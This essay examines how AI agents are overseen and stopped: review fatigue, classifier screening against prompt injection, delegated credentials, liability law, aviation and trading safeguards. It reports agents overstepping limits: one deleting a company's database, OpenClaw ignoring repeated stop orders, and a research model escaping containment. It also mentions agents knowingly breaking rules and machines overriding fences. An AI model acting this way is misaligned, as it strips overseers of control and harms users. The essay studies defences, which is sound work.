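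The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the classifier still missed 11 per cent. Willison worries more about prompt injection. In an outside company's test, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded even with all permission checks off, so the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the screening. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier missed 7 per cent of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

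Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This makes sense while the classifier misses one dangerous command in nine, but it leaves the reviewer with only the rare and difficult cases, much as Bainbridge described. Screening also gives people more finished work to check. Business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25 per cent more pull requests.

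### Deliberate friction

Passi and Singh propose adding friction, meaning deliberate points where people can inspect, question or stop an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to do this. A reviewer could write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before approving something important. Their list also includes breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and regular practice without AI. Jovchevski and colleagues propose "reflection machines", which prompt people to examine their own reasoning, and "defeaters", which give them reasons to doubt a recommendation.

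The evidence for these ideas comes mostly from other settings. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on AI-assisted decisions in which making people think before accepting the AI's advice reduced their overreliance on it. They add that users may dislike such systems. The experiment did not involve weeks of approving an agent's actions, and people could learn to click through a question meant to make them think, as they do with an approval prompt.

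Friction also takes time. If each question takes 30 seconds, asking it for 100 actions a day takes 50 minutes, while asking it for five takes two and a half. Friction is therefore practical only if another process has already handled the routine actions, and the questions won't help if that process treated the dangerous action as routine.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as airports do with staff who X-ray baggage. Anthropic did essentially this with its testers, and a company could do the same with its own reviewers. The method is safe because the software changes only the text of the prompt and never runs the command. If the company planted one error each working day, a reviewer who meets one real error a month would see about 20 more. The company would learn how many errors its reviewers catch, and reviewers would see errors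 often enough to expect them.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. Reviewers might then concentrate on recognising the planted errors. The results are more useful if the company treats a low score as a reason to send reviewers fewer requests or give them more time for each.

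## The assumption that a person answers for every account

When a clerk issues a refund through a shop's dashboard, the log records the clerk's email address. If the refund was wrong, the shop knows whom to question, and a bank or customer with a complaint knows whom to contact or sue. Knowing this discourages the clerk from sending refunds to friends. This system assumes that the person named on the account took the actions in its log and has something to lose. When an agent uses the account, both assumptions can fail even if everyone stays within the technical limits.

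### How a name deters misuse

A simple model of deterrence compares what someone could gain by misusing an account with

expected penalty = chance that the employer can prove who did it × cost of the punishment

Suppose a clerk could send $500 in false refunds to a friend. If the shop has a 50 per cent chance of proving it, and dismissal would cost the clerk $20,000, the expected penalty is $10,000. Now suppose an agent also issues refunds through the clerk's login. The clerk can blame the agent, and if that cuts the chance of proof to 2 per cent, the expected penalty falls to $400, less than the gain. Lending a login to an agent therefore weakens the deterrent for the login's owner, although few clerks calculate like this and most are honest for other reasons.

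Punishment cannot deter an agent, which has no wages, licence or liberty to lose. It can still influence the people who deploy the agent, because they choose its permissions and can switch it off. This works only if someone can trace the agent's actions to those people.

### Borrowed logins, copies and chains

The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains login standards used across the web, called sharing logins with agents the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) reports that private equity firms have let AI assistants use partners' logins to read email and documents about planned mergers, and that insurers' agents have decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. These examples come from the foundation's members, so they don't show how common the practice is.

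An investigator may be unable to tell afterwards who did what. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an employee's agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m., following instructions on a web page. The log names only the employee, who could be innocent and have no way to prove it.

Security software often treats an account as one actor with fairly regular habits, so two logins from distant cities within a minute suggest a stolen password. Forty copies of a shop's agent sharing one account could produce that pattern all day. If one copy starts issuing bad refunds, the shop can block the account, which also stops the other 39, or leave it open while somebody works out which copy is at fault.

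Giving an agent its own account doesn't ensure that a person answers for what it does. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a purchasing agent that runs on an existing service account, which is meant for software rather than a person. The agent places orders without competition and changes suppliers' bank details. The company can tell which account was used, but the agent has no named sponsor, so no particular person has to explain its actions.

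Agents can also call other agents. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person to a personal agent, then to a specialised agent, and then to an outside company's agent. The service at the end may see only the last agent. In that case, if the agent orders the wrong goods, the seller cannot tell whose money it was spending.

### One token with two names

A delegated credential names both the agent and the person or organisation it acts for, and limits what the agent may do. Companies can already issue one with OAuth, the standard behind buttons that let an app see a user's calendar. OAuth gives the app a token, a string of characters that the app presents in place of the user's password. An extension called token exchange, which dates from January 2020, can identify both the agent and whoever it acts for in one token.

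Suppose Maria manages refunds at the shop and wants an agent to handle the small ones.

1. Maria logs in to the shop's authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, and approves the agent for small refunds.
2. The agent sends the server one token that represents Maria and another that proves its own identity.
3. The server checks that Maria may issue refunds and that this agent may act for her. It then creates a narrower token and signs it, so that any later change to the text would invalidate the signature.
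4. The agent attaches the new token to each refund request, and the payment service checks the signature and the limits before sending any money.

The token might contain the following:

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("sub") | Maria | Identifies the person the agent acts for |
| Actor ("act") | refund-agent-07 | Identifies the agent making the request |
| Audience | The payment service | Other services reject the token |
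| Action | Create refunds | The agent can't trigger payouts or change bank details |
| Limit | $50 per refund, $500 in total | The service rejects larger amounts |
| Expiry | 10:10, ten minutes after issue | The service rejects later requests |

A request at 10:05 to refund $180 for a vase would fail, and so would a request at 10:11 to refund $30. The log would show a successful refund as made by refund-agent-07, acting for Maria.

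A limit on total refunds matters as much as the limit per refund. At 25 requests a second, an agent could issue 15,000 refunds of $50 in ten minutes, worth $750,000. A token can't track the total because it is a fixed piece of text, so the payment service has to. The service also has to decide whether to count spending per agent or per person. If Maria has 20 copies of the agent and each has its own $500 token, they can refund $10,000 between them unless the service adds up everything spent in Maria's name.

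The OpenID Foundation recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes, although its members have seen companies store tokens that last four months. A short life limits what a thief can do with a stolen token but doesn't stop them from using it immediately. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, points to an additional standard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the agent to prove with every request that it holds a secret key. A thief would then need the key as well as the token.

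Token exchange works less well for chains of agents. A token can list earlier agents in the "act" field, but under the standard a service must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. The list helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't limit what the last agent can do. Each exchange should therefore also restrict the permissions, so that an agent with a $500 limit can pass on at most $500. Engineers are developing a format called transaction tokens to carry such limits along a chain.

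### Signed requests and payment mandates

The shop and its payment service can agree in advance on which tokens to accept. A website has no such agreement with a stranger's agent. A method called Web Bot Auth lets the agent's operator publish a public key and sign each request with the matching secret key. The website uses the public key to check the signature, which is much harder to fake than the line of text that normally identifies a program.

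Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists early adopters of signed requests, such as Block, which makes an agent called Goose, and Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI applications. The signature usually identifies the company running the agent, not the customer who sent it. Akamai, another company that protects websites, says the method verifies a request's origin but does not define trust.

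Payments need something more specific, because the bank also has to know what the shopper wanted. A payment mandate is a signed record of the shopper's instructions. In the protocol Google announced in September 2025, an "intent mandate" can set conditions in advance, such as running shoes for under $100, and a "cart mandate" records the shopper's approval of particular goods at a particular price. If the agent spends $140, the bank can compare the purchase with the mandate.

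Other companies have developed similar records. According to Akamai, Skyfire's KYAPay ties a payment authorisation to the identity of the agent and the person it acts for. *The Three Levels* reports that Mastercard has published Verifiable Intent, a protocol it developed with Google that creates a tamper-resistant record. A shopper's mandate is useful only if the seller and the bank can both read it, so competing formats could delay its benefits.

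### The standards in late 2026

Companies can already identify the agents they run themselves. NIST recommends OAuth together with SPIFFE, a standard that gives each running program its own identity. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, is extending this kind of identity to programs that work across several systems.

Basic questions about identifying agents remain open. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, where participants discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it. OAuth has not always been precise about this difference, which matters to a shop with 40 copies of one agent because it needs to know which of them to stop. The meeting also included a session on tracing delegation between agents,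 in a format the IETF uses to explore topics before deciding whether to set up a working group.

NIST has mostly gathered opinions and issued general advice so far. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it asked how a company might identify its agents and what information about each one is essential. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which apply to people's tokens as well as agents'.

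A company can require its own agents to use delegated credentials, but it has little control over a customer's agent that logs in with the customer's password. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure logins, is in the early stages of exploring credentials that would link agents to their users. NIST also says that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is easier.

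### What identity cannot settle

Suppose refund-agent-07 refunds $45 for a vase that arrived intact. The refund is wrong even though the token is genuine, the amount is within the limit and the log correctly names both Maria and the agent. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, argues that the web's new identity systems will show a site who is requesting access but not whether to grant it.

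Prosopo (2026), which sells bot protection, compares signed requests to the padlock in a web browser. The padlock confirms that a site belongs to whoever its certificate names, but fraudsters have profited from people who thought it meant the site was honest. Similarly, a website that has identified an agent still has to decide which pages the agent may visit and how often.

One reader of NIST's post objected that an agent can switch tools or delegate part of its task, so that each step is validly authorised but the task as a whole departs from what the user wanted. Another, David Forbes, argued that a system should establish an agent's authority separately for each consequential action, and refuse the action if it can't.

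There is still a good case for building identity first. SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?* starts from the premise that an agent's authority has to come from a person or an organisation, however independently the agent works. A seller cannot rely on a mandate to spend $100 without knowing who gave it. Identity also makes it possible to act on bad judgments afterwards, because a shop can block an agent that has cheated it or bill the agent's owner.

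Recording people's intentions creates a privacy risk that recording their identities alone does not. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their current employer finding out. That instruction reveals more than a log of visits to airline websites would, and the airline needs only a small part of it. A system that passed on the whole instruction to prove what the customer wanted would expose more than most web tracking does. It may therefore be better to leave some of the customer's intent unrecorded.

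Mandates also work only for wishes that people can write down. If a shopper signs a mandate for "running shoes for under $100" and forgets to mention the size, the signed mandate permits the agent to buy shoes in the wrong size.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Companies can disagree about whose permission an agent needs. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself and looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent has the same permissions as the customer who directs it. In March 2026 a federal judge in California distinguished the customer's permission from Amazon's and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. An appeals court then put the order on hold.

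In *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Chaffer presents the dispute as a choice between platforms' own rules and open protocols for identity and delegation. If platforms set the rules, agents may work only where a platform lets them. Amazon has a security reason to know what is using its customers' accounts, but it may also have a commercial one. Flanagan notes that agents threaten some business models when they compare prices and complete purchases without anyone seeing an advertisement.

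A delegated credential would end the concealment, since Amazon would see both the customer's name and the agent's, but Amazon could still refuse the agent access. If sites routinely turn away agents that identify themselves, the makers of agents will have a reason to keep using customers' logins, and it will be no easier to work out who did what. Perplexity's argument is stronger for a tool that the customer directs click by click than for an agent that chooses its own steps, because permission given to such an agent covers actions the customer hasn't thought of.

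### Contracts and the missing second defendant

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If a shop's purchasing agent orders 500 vases from a supplier's sales agent, the shop can't escape the contract just by showing that nobody there read the order. Under the drafters' commentary, such a program is a tool and its user is responsible for the results. The drafters also considered programs that might one day learn and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to them.

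The Act protects a person who makes a mistake when dealing with somebody else's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the program gave no chance to correct it. It has no equivalent protection for a user whose own program makes the mistake. The shop with 500 unwanted vases would have to rely on general contract law.

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as an estate agent acting for a landlord. The agent's authorised actions bind the landlord, who is called the principal. An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the user remains responsible. But a human agent who exceeds the principal's instructions can also be personally liable, which means the victim may have two people to sue. With software, the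 victim can sue only the user, unless a court also holds the developer liable.

Courts have so far been unwilling to let companies blame their software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also cites an American ruling that allowed a claim against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the basis that the company itself, rather than its software, may have acted as the employer's agent.

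Blycha and colleagues nevertheless see a "legal attribution gap". Technical records can show that somebody authorised an agent, but not whether that person was entitled to do so or who is legally responsible for the agent. Maria's token proves that the server approved her request, but her employment contract might still limit her to refunds of $20. Lawyers have long dealt with such questions for human staff, slowly and one case at a time, so the new difficulty is mainly the number of cases that agents could produce.

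### Negligence, crime and the developer

The gap is widest in criminal law, where serious offences usually require a guilty mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers a case in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. The agent is not a legal person, the user didn't intend the crime, and the developer could not have predicted it. When several agents work together, it is even harder to find one responsible person, a difficulty business ethicists call the problem of "many hands". The study proposes strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for users who take risks that are common knowledge. It rejects holding the agent itself responsible because doing so would be impractical.

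In civil cases the usual route is negligence. American courts sometimes use a formula associated with the judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose an agent with a broad token has a 1 per cent chance each year of leaking customers' records, which would cost the customers $500,000. P × L is then $5,000. If an engineer could prevent the leak by spending a day narrowing the token, at a cost of $800, B is less than P × L and the company would be negligent not to do it.

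Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the formula fails for AI because nobody can say what it would cost to inspect a neural network well enough to prevent its errors. This is a problem if the only precaution is a better model. But a court can assess the cost of narrower access tokens and spending limits without understanding why the model did what it did.

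Legislators could instead shift more of the liability to developers. The SAFE AI Act, an American discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Blycha and colleagues warn that holding companies strictly liable for the agents they deploy would discourage deployment unless the companies also had practical ways to manage and insure the risk. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case may show how far developers are already liable under existing law.

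### Oversight duties and registers

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem partly through Article 14, which requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. This duty probably wouldn't cover a shop's refund agent. Htin objects that such laws require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. If people can't reliably catch a system's errors, a law that makes them responsible for doing so guarantees that they will fail.

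The Act gives separate duties to the "provider" who develops a system and the "deployer" who uses it. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that this division breaks down when a deployer takes a freely available model, builds an agent around it and connects it to a live database. They are right that the model's developer didn't create the agent. But the Act addresses part of their objection by treating a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider.

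The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, may help victims more directly. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a defect caused the harm, and the victim can show that it probably did, the court must presume the causal link and the manufacturer has to rebut it. Good logs would help the manufacturer do so.

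Some researchers want governments to register agents. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed registering and identifying autonomous agents as part of the legal infrastructure she thinks AI needs. Companies already have to register, partly so that others can find out whom to sue. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would tie each AI system to at least one identified person or company, whose authority over the system could lapse or end.

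A register would help the seller who receives an order from an unknown agent at the end of a long chain. It would do little about an agent that uses its owner's password, because the seller wouldn't know an agent was involved. Registration therefore depends on sellers recognising agents and refusing unregistered ones. A fraudster could also register a company with no assets and run agents through it, so a useful register might have to require insurance as well as a name.

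### The moral crumple zone

The person named as responsible may be the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

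Htin's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The automated system failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver bore some blame, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person to watch a system that seldom needed help, a task people do badly.

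The shop's reviewer could end up in the same position. Someone who approves 200 refunds an hour has 18 seconds for each, and the log will show a deliberate click on "allow". Delegated credentials could make this worse, because Maria's name appears on every refund the agent issues, although her manager may have chosen the agent, set the limits and given her no time to check. A log that also recorded who made those decisions would show an investigator who else may be responsible.

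### Who stood trial after the two aviation cases

Courts have had to decide whom to blame in the two cases where TCAS and a controller gave opposite orders. After the near miss over Japan in 2001, prosecutors charged the trainee controller and the supervising instructor with professional negligence resulting in injury. According to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, a Tokyo court acquitted both, but a higher court convicted them on appeal. The trainee received a one-year prison sentence and the instructor 18 months, both suspended. The Supreme Court upheld the sentences in October 2010, and both controllers lost their jobs because Japanese government employees cannot have a criminal record.

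Prosecutors did not pursue the captain who had descended against the resolution advisory, citing a lack of evidence. Investigators had found that nothing in the international rules, Japanese regulations or the airline's manuals required pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, but nobody stood trial for that omission.

The Japanese case only partly fits Elish's idea. The controllers had real control over the instruction, and they gave it to the wrong flight. Calling them a crumple zone understates their error. But a missing rule and incomplete training made the error so dangerous, and the criminal case left out the people responsible for those gaps.

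After the Überlingen collision, prosecutors in Switzerland charged eight employees of Skyguide, the air traffic control company. In 2007 a court convicted four of them of negligent manslaughter, giving three managers suspended prison sentences and fining the fourth employee. Blame had shifted from the control room's staff to its managers, which looks like evidence against Elish.

The Skyguide case is weaker evidence than it seems, because the controller could not have stood trial. In February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. The pilots of both aircraft were also dead. Nobody can tell whether the prosecutors would have charged the managers if the controller had lived. The case does show that a court can hold managers responsible when there is evidence of what they decided, as there was about Skyguide's night shifts.

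Prosecution can also harm safety by discouraging people from reporting mistakes. Supporters of "just culture", an approach in aviation that protects people who report honest mistakes, often cite the Japanese convictions as an example. Engineers who expect to be blamed for an agent's actions would have the same reason to keep quiet about a deletion that they managed to reverse. Public records of agent incidents are already sparse, and the people who could add details are often those most at risk of being blamed.

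## Which aviation fixes work for software agents

Aviation's remedies for conflicting orders depend on conditions that software doesn't always meet. For example, a controller can stop directing an aircraft during a resolution advisory because the pilot announces it on a shared frequency. Katz and colleagues report that the risk of a mid-air collision for large jets fell by a factor of nearly 100 between 1970 and 2025. But radar, training and procedures improved over the same period, so the figure doesn't show how much any single remedy contributed.

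| Aviation remedy | What it depends on | Nearest software version |
|---|---|---|
| Precedence rule | A narrow system that regulators have tested | A fixed limit or stop order that outranks the agent |
| Announcing a manoeuvre | A shared frequency and a controller who listens | A lock that keeps other operators out during a change |
| Coordination between machines | A common protocol and only two directions | Version checks and agreed tie-breaks |
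| Automatic execution | A short, gentle manoeuvre | A limit that blocks actions without waiting for a person |
| Reversal | A clear view of what the other aircraft is doing | Automatic undo when another operator departs from the plan |
| One rule for everyone | Regulators with power over every airline | Conditions for using a shared market or service |
| Independent investigation | Flight recordings and legal powers | Incident databases and companies' own reports |

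### Limits and stop orders above the agent

Four properties justify ranking TCAS above the controller. It has fresher data and one narrow goal, can give only a few orders, and uses logic that regulators approved after extensive tests. A general agent often has fresher data than its supervisor, but it lacks the other three.

Testing TCAS is feasible because it gives only a small number of orders. Developers simulate encounters between aircraft and check how each order turns out. They use statistical models, some of which Katz and colleagues trace to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Software agents are harder to test this way because nobody can list every command they might write. Even small changes to TCAS also require extensive analysis before approval. Under the same standard, a company that moved its agent to a new model every few months would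 have to repeat the analysis each time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls structured safety arguments a goal to build towards, and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation is hard.

Something much simpler than an agent or its supervisor, such as a limit of $50 per refund or an order to stop, is a better candidate for top priority than either of them. Always ranking the supervisor first isn't enough, because supervisors give mistaken instructions and approve actions they should have refused. But the Überlingen collision doesn't imply that an agent should outrank its supervisor.

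Limits and stop orders also avoid the problem that the Tupolev's crew faced, which was having to choose between contradictory instructions to climb and to descend. Prohibitions never contradict each other, because an agent can obey them all by doing nothing. If a shop has a $50 limit and a ban on refunds to one customer, and a manager then orders a stop, the agent can comply with all three. A conflict arises only when somebody tells the agent to do something that a prohibition rules out, and under the precedence rule the agent then follows the prohibition.

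A program can check rules of this kind. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, translate the duties of pilots and controllers, including the priority of an RA, into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and when. Two of their patterns would suit an agent:

- ¬α **W** β: action α must not happen before authorisation β.
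- **G**(α → **F**≤δ β): whenever α happens, β must follow within δ seconds.

If α is a refund above $50 and β is a manager's approval, the ¬α **W** β pattern forbids large refunds until the manager approves. One approval would also permit every later refund, so the shop would have to apply the rule to each refund separately. In the other pattern, α could be a stop order, β the end of the agent's activity, and δ the longest acceptable delay.

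Luvini and colleagues' monitor gave the expected verdict in all 1,495 artificial situations and identified the deviations that investigators had documented at Überlingen. On real radio traffic it scored 0.85, on a scale where 1 means no missed violations and no false alarms. Real traffic is harder because a program first has to turn speech into facts, such as which aircraft the controller was addressing. A shop's payment records are much tidier, so a limit on amounts should be easier to check. A rule that depends on whether the user "agreed" to something would be harder, because a program would again have to turn language into facts.

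The payment service or another program outside the agent should enforce the ranking. *Why Should I Obey a Machine?*, a CASTAC essay by a social scientist on a NASA project, cites a Russian pilot who thought it natural for the Tupolev's crew to obey the voice that sounded more concerned. The essay warns against assuming that training can settle such conflicts of authority. The wording and order of instructions can also sway a language model, but they don't affect a payment service that rejects every refund above $50.

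### Machines that refuse

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that a machine that always obeys can be unsafe. A guide dog that sees a car coming refuses to cross the road, even if its handler tells it to go. Mirsky describes five steps by which a machine could make a similar decision. Here they are in an invented example, in which a shop's manager tells an agent to refund everyone who bought a blue vase, after a batch of 50 arrived cracked:

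1. The agent has a standing goal, which is to settle refunds in line with the shop's policy.
2. It interprets the immediate instruction, to refund the buyers of blue vases.
3. It infers the plan behind the instruction, which is to compensate people whose vases were cracked.
4. It checks whether the plan and the instruction fit its goals. The shop has sold 1,000 blue vases, so 950 of the refunds would go to customers with nothing to complain about.
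5. It mediates, for instance by asking whether the manager meant only the faulty batch.

A $50 limit would not have prevented those 950 refunds if the vases cost $30 each. An agent that can question or refuse an instruction therefore protects against some mistakes that a limit does not prevent.

In many of Mirsky's examples, the machine disobeys by holding back. A robotic vacuum cleaner refuses to continue when a small animal is in its path, and a surgical robot pauses stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding. In other examples, the machine overrides a limit, as when a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to remove explosives from a fire. Holding back by mistake usually causes a delay, and a person can repeat the instruction or do the job by hand, but overriding a limit by mistake can cause the harm the limit was meant to prevent. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had also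 decided that a drastic step would help it finish its task.

Under a similar rule in aviation, a crew with a good reason may decline an order to climb, but must never descend when told to climb. The equivalent rule for agents would let them refuse an instruction to act, but never exceed a fixed limit or refuse an instruction to stop. This mostly agrees with Mirsky's conditions, which include clearly defined boundaries and "ultimate control" for human designers. Mirsky also proposes starting with settings where the machine and its human teammates fully share their objectives. That is a lot to assume of current agents, some of which knowingly break rules.

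The main objection to an absolute stop order is that stopping can itself do harm. A person may halt an agent that is halfway through repairing a failing service, or an impostor may send the order to disrupt a business. A company can reduce the risk from impostors by checking who sent the order, and by letting many employees stop an agent but only a few restart it. The risk of interrupting a repair depends on the state in which the agent leaves the service.

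### What a working stop needs

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The same approach had worked on a small test inbox. According to her explanation, quoted by Willison, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more text, and her instruction to wait was lost. The agent started deleting emails. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. Yue sent it a question and then three increasingly blunt orders to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

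Compaction explains why the original limit disappeared, but not why the agent didn't follow three new orders. It may not have checked for messages until it had finished a series of steps. A message works only if the agent reads it and acts on it, and an agent that needs stopping may not do either.

A reliable stop therefore has to bypass the agent. Someone can end the program, cancel its credential, or have the email service reject its requests. Cancelling a credential works even if the agent runs on a stranger's computer, but only once the service checks for the cancellation. A service that checks only the expiry time would keep accepting a ten-minute token until it expired. The stop also has to end anything the agent has started, because a script it launched on another server can keep running after the agent has ended.

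The work also needs a safe stopping point. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new database and deletes each old record after copying it. If somebody stops it halfway, each database holds half of the customers, and the shop's website can find only half of them. Databases can avoid this with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. An agent that works across several companies' systems can rarely put everything into one transaction, so it needs a way to undo each step or a record of how far it got.

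Finally, the company has to know how long it takes to stop its agents. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of the lab's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Their output also stops if the system itself goes down. A breakdown can interrupt a lot of legitimate research, but it shouldn't leave models running with no way to stop them.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's target in August was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity reaching its monitoring system. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and otherwise had to pause the activity. If every step took as long as allowed, the total would be

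halt time = 30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds = 60 minutes 35 seconds

An agent making two changes a second would make 7,270 changes in 60 minutes and 35 seconds, but only 70 of them during the last 35 seconds. Making the switch faster would help very little, while detecting the problem ten minutes sooner would prevent 1,200.

In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a research model got out of its restricted training environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Detection was faster than the target, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

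A company therefore has to test its automatic stop under realistic conditions and confirm each time that the activity has ended. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises an analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, which found that when automatic protections fail, they can delay or mislead the crew's diagnosis. Similarly, a person who has acknowledged an alert from a software system could easily assume that the automatic stop has worked.

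### Knight Capital and limits on trading

Automated trading has had to solve the same problem at much higher speeds. On 1 August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that a defect prevented the firm's automated router from recognising when it had filled an order. The router had no discretion, so the case is evidence about how fast automated systems act and how quickly they must be stopped, not about an agent's judgment. It sent about 1,500 orders a second and would have sent another 52,000 during a shutdown that took only 35 seconds.

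Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, according to the SEC, the American securities regulator. The firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and did not act on them that day. Knight also had a risk-monitoring tool, but according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, it was not linked to order entry, so it could not stop orders when the firm exceeded its own limits. The orders continued while technicians looked for the fault.

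Stopping the router did not end the problem, because Knight had no safe state to return to. According to the SEC's order, as quoted by Courthouse News, Knight held unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion more in shares than it owned. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

By a rough estimate, an automatic limit could have prevented most of the loss. If the two positions, which totaled $6.65 billion, grew steadily over the 45 minutes, they grew by about $148 million a minute. A limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $7 million.

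American rules already required a limit of this kind. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, took effect in 2011. It requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls for erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital thresholds. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule. The case supports automatic limits, but it also shows that a firm can be subject to a rule and still lack a working control. It is hard to tell how many losses the rule has prevented since, because blocked orders seldom become news.

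Stock exchanges also use trading halts, which apply to everyone, not just the firm at fault. After prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, the exchanges adopted a plan to contain such swings in individual stocks (SEC order, Federal Register, 2024). Each stock has a band of permitted prices, and if either buyers or sellers move outside it and the stock doesn't recover within 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes and restarts with an auction (Moise, 2023). The 15-second wait lets a momentary gap in offers pass, and the five-minute pause gives people time to respond to real news.

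Halting trading in one stock would probably not have saved Knight, whose positions covered more than 150 companies. An online shop might want both a limit on each operator and a halt on the shared system, because they protect against different things. It could cap the refunds each agent can make and pause all refunds if the hourly total were far above normal.

There is more evidence about the halts than about the limits on brokers. In *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, Hughes found that trading pauses fell by more than 75 per cent after a change in how the plan chose the starting price for stocks that hadn't traded in the opening auction. Most of the earlier pauses therefore seem to have come from a poor choice of reference price. A company that limits its agents' activity could make the same mistake, for instance by judging activity on a holiday weekend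 against that of an ordinary Tuesday.

Broad halts seem to have worse side effects than narrow ones. American exchanges also stop all trading when the S&P 500 share index falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent from the previous day's close, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* reports that research by the exchanges' industry body found that halts work. But firms that regularly offer to buy and sell shares became more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after halts in one stock. The exchanges have an interest in the research's conclusions, but this difference gives companies a reason to stop one agent or one kind of action before they stop everything.

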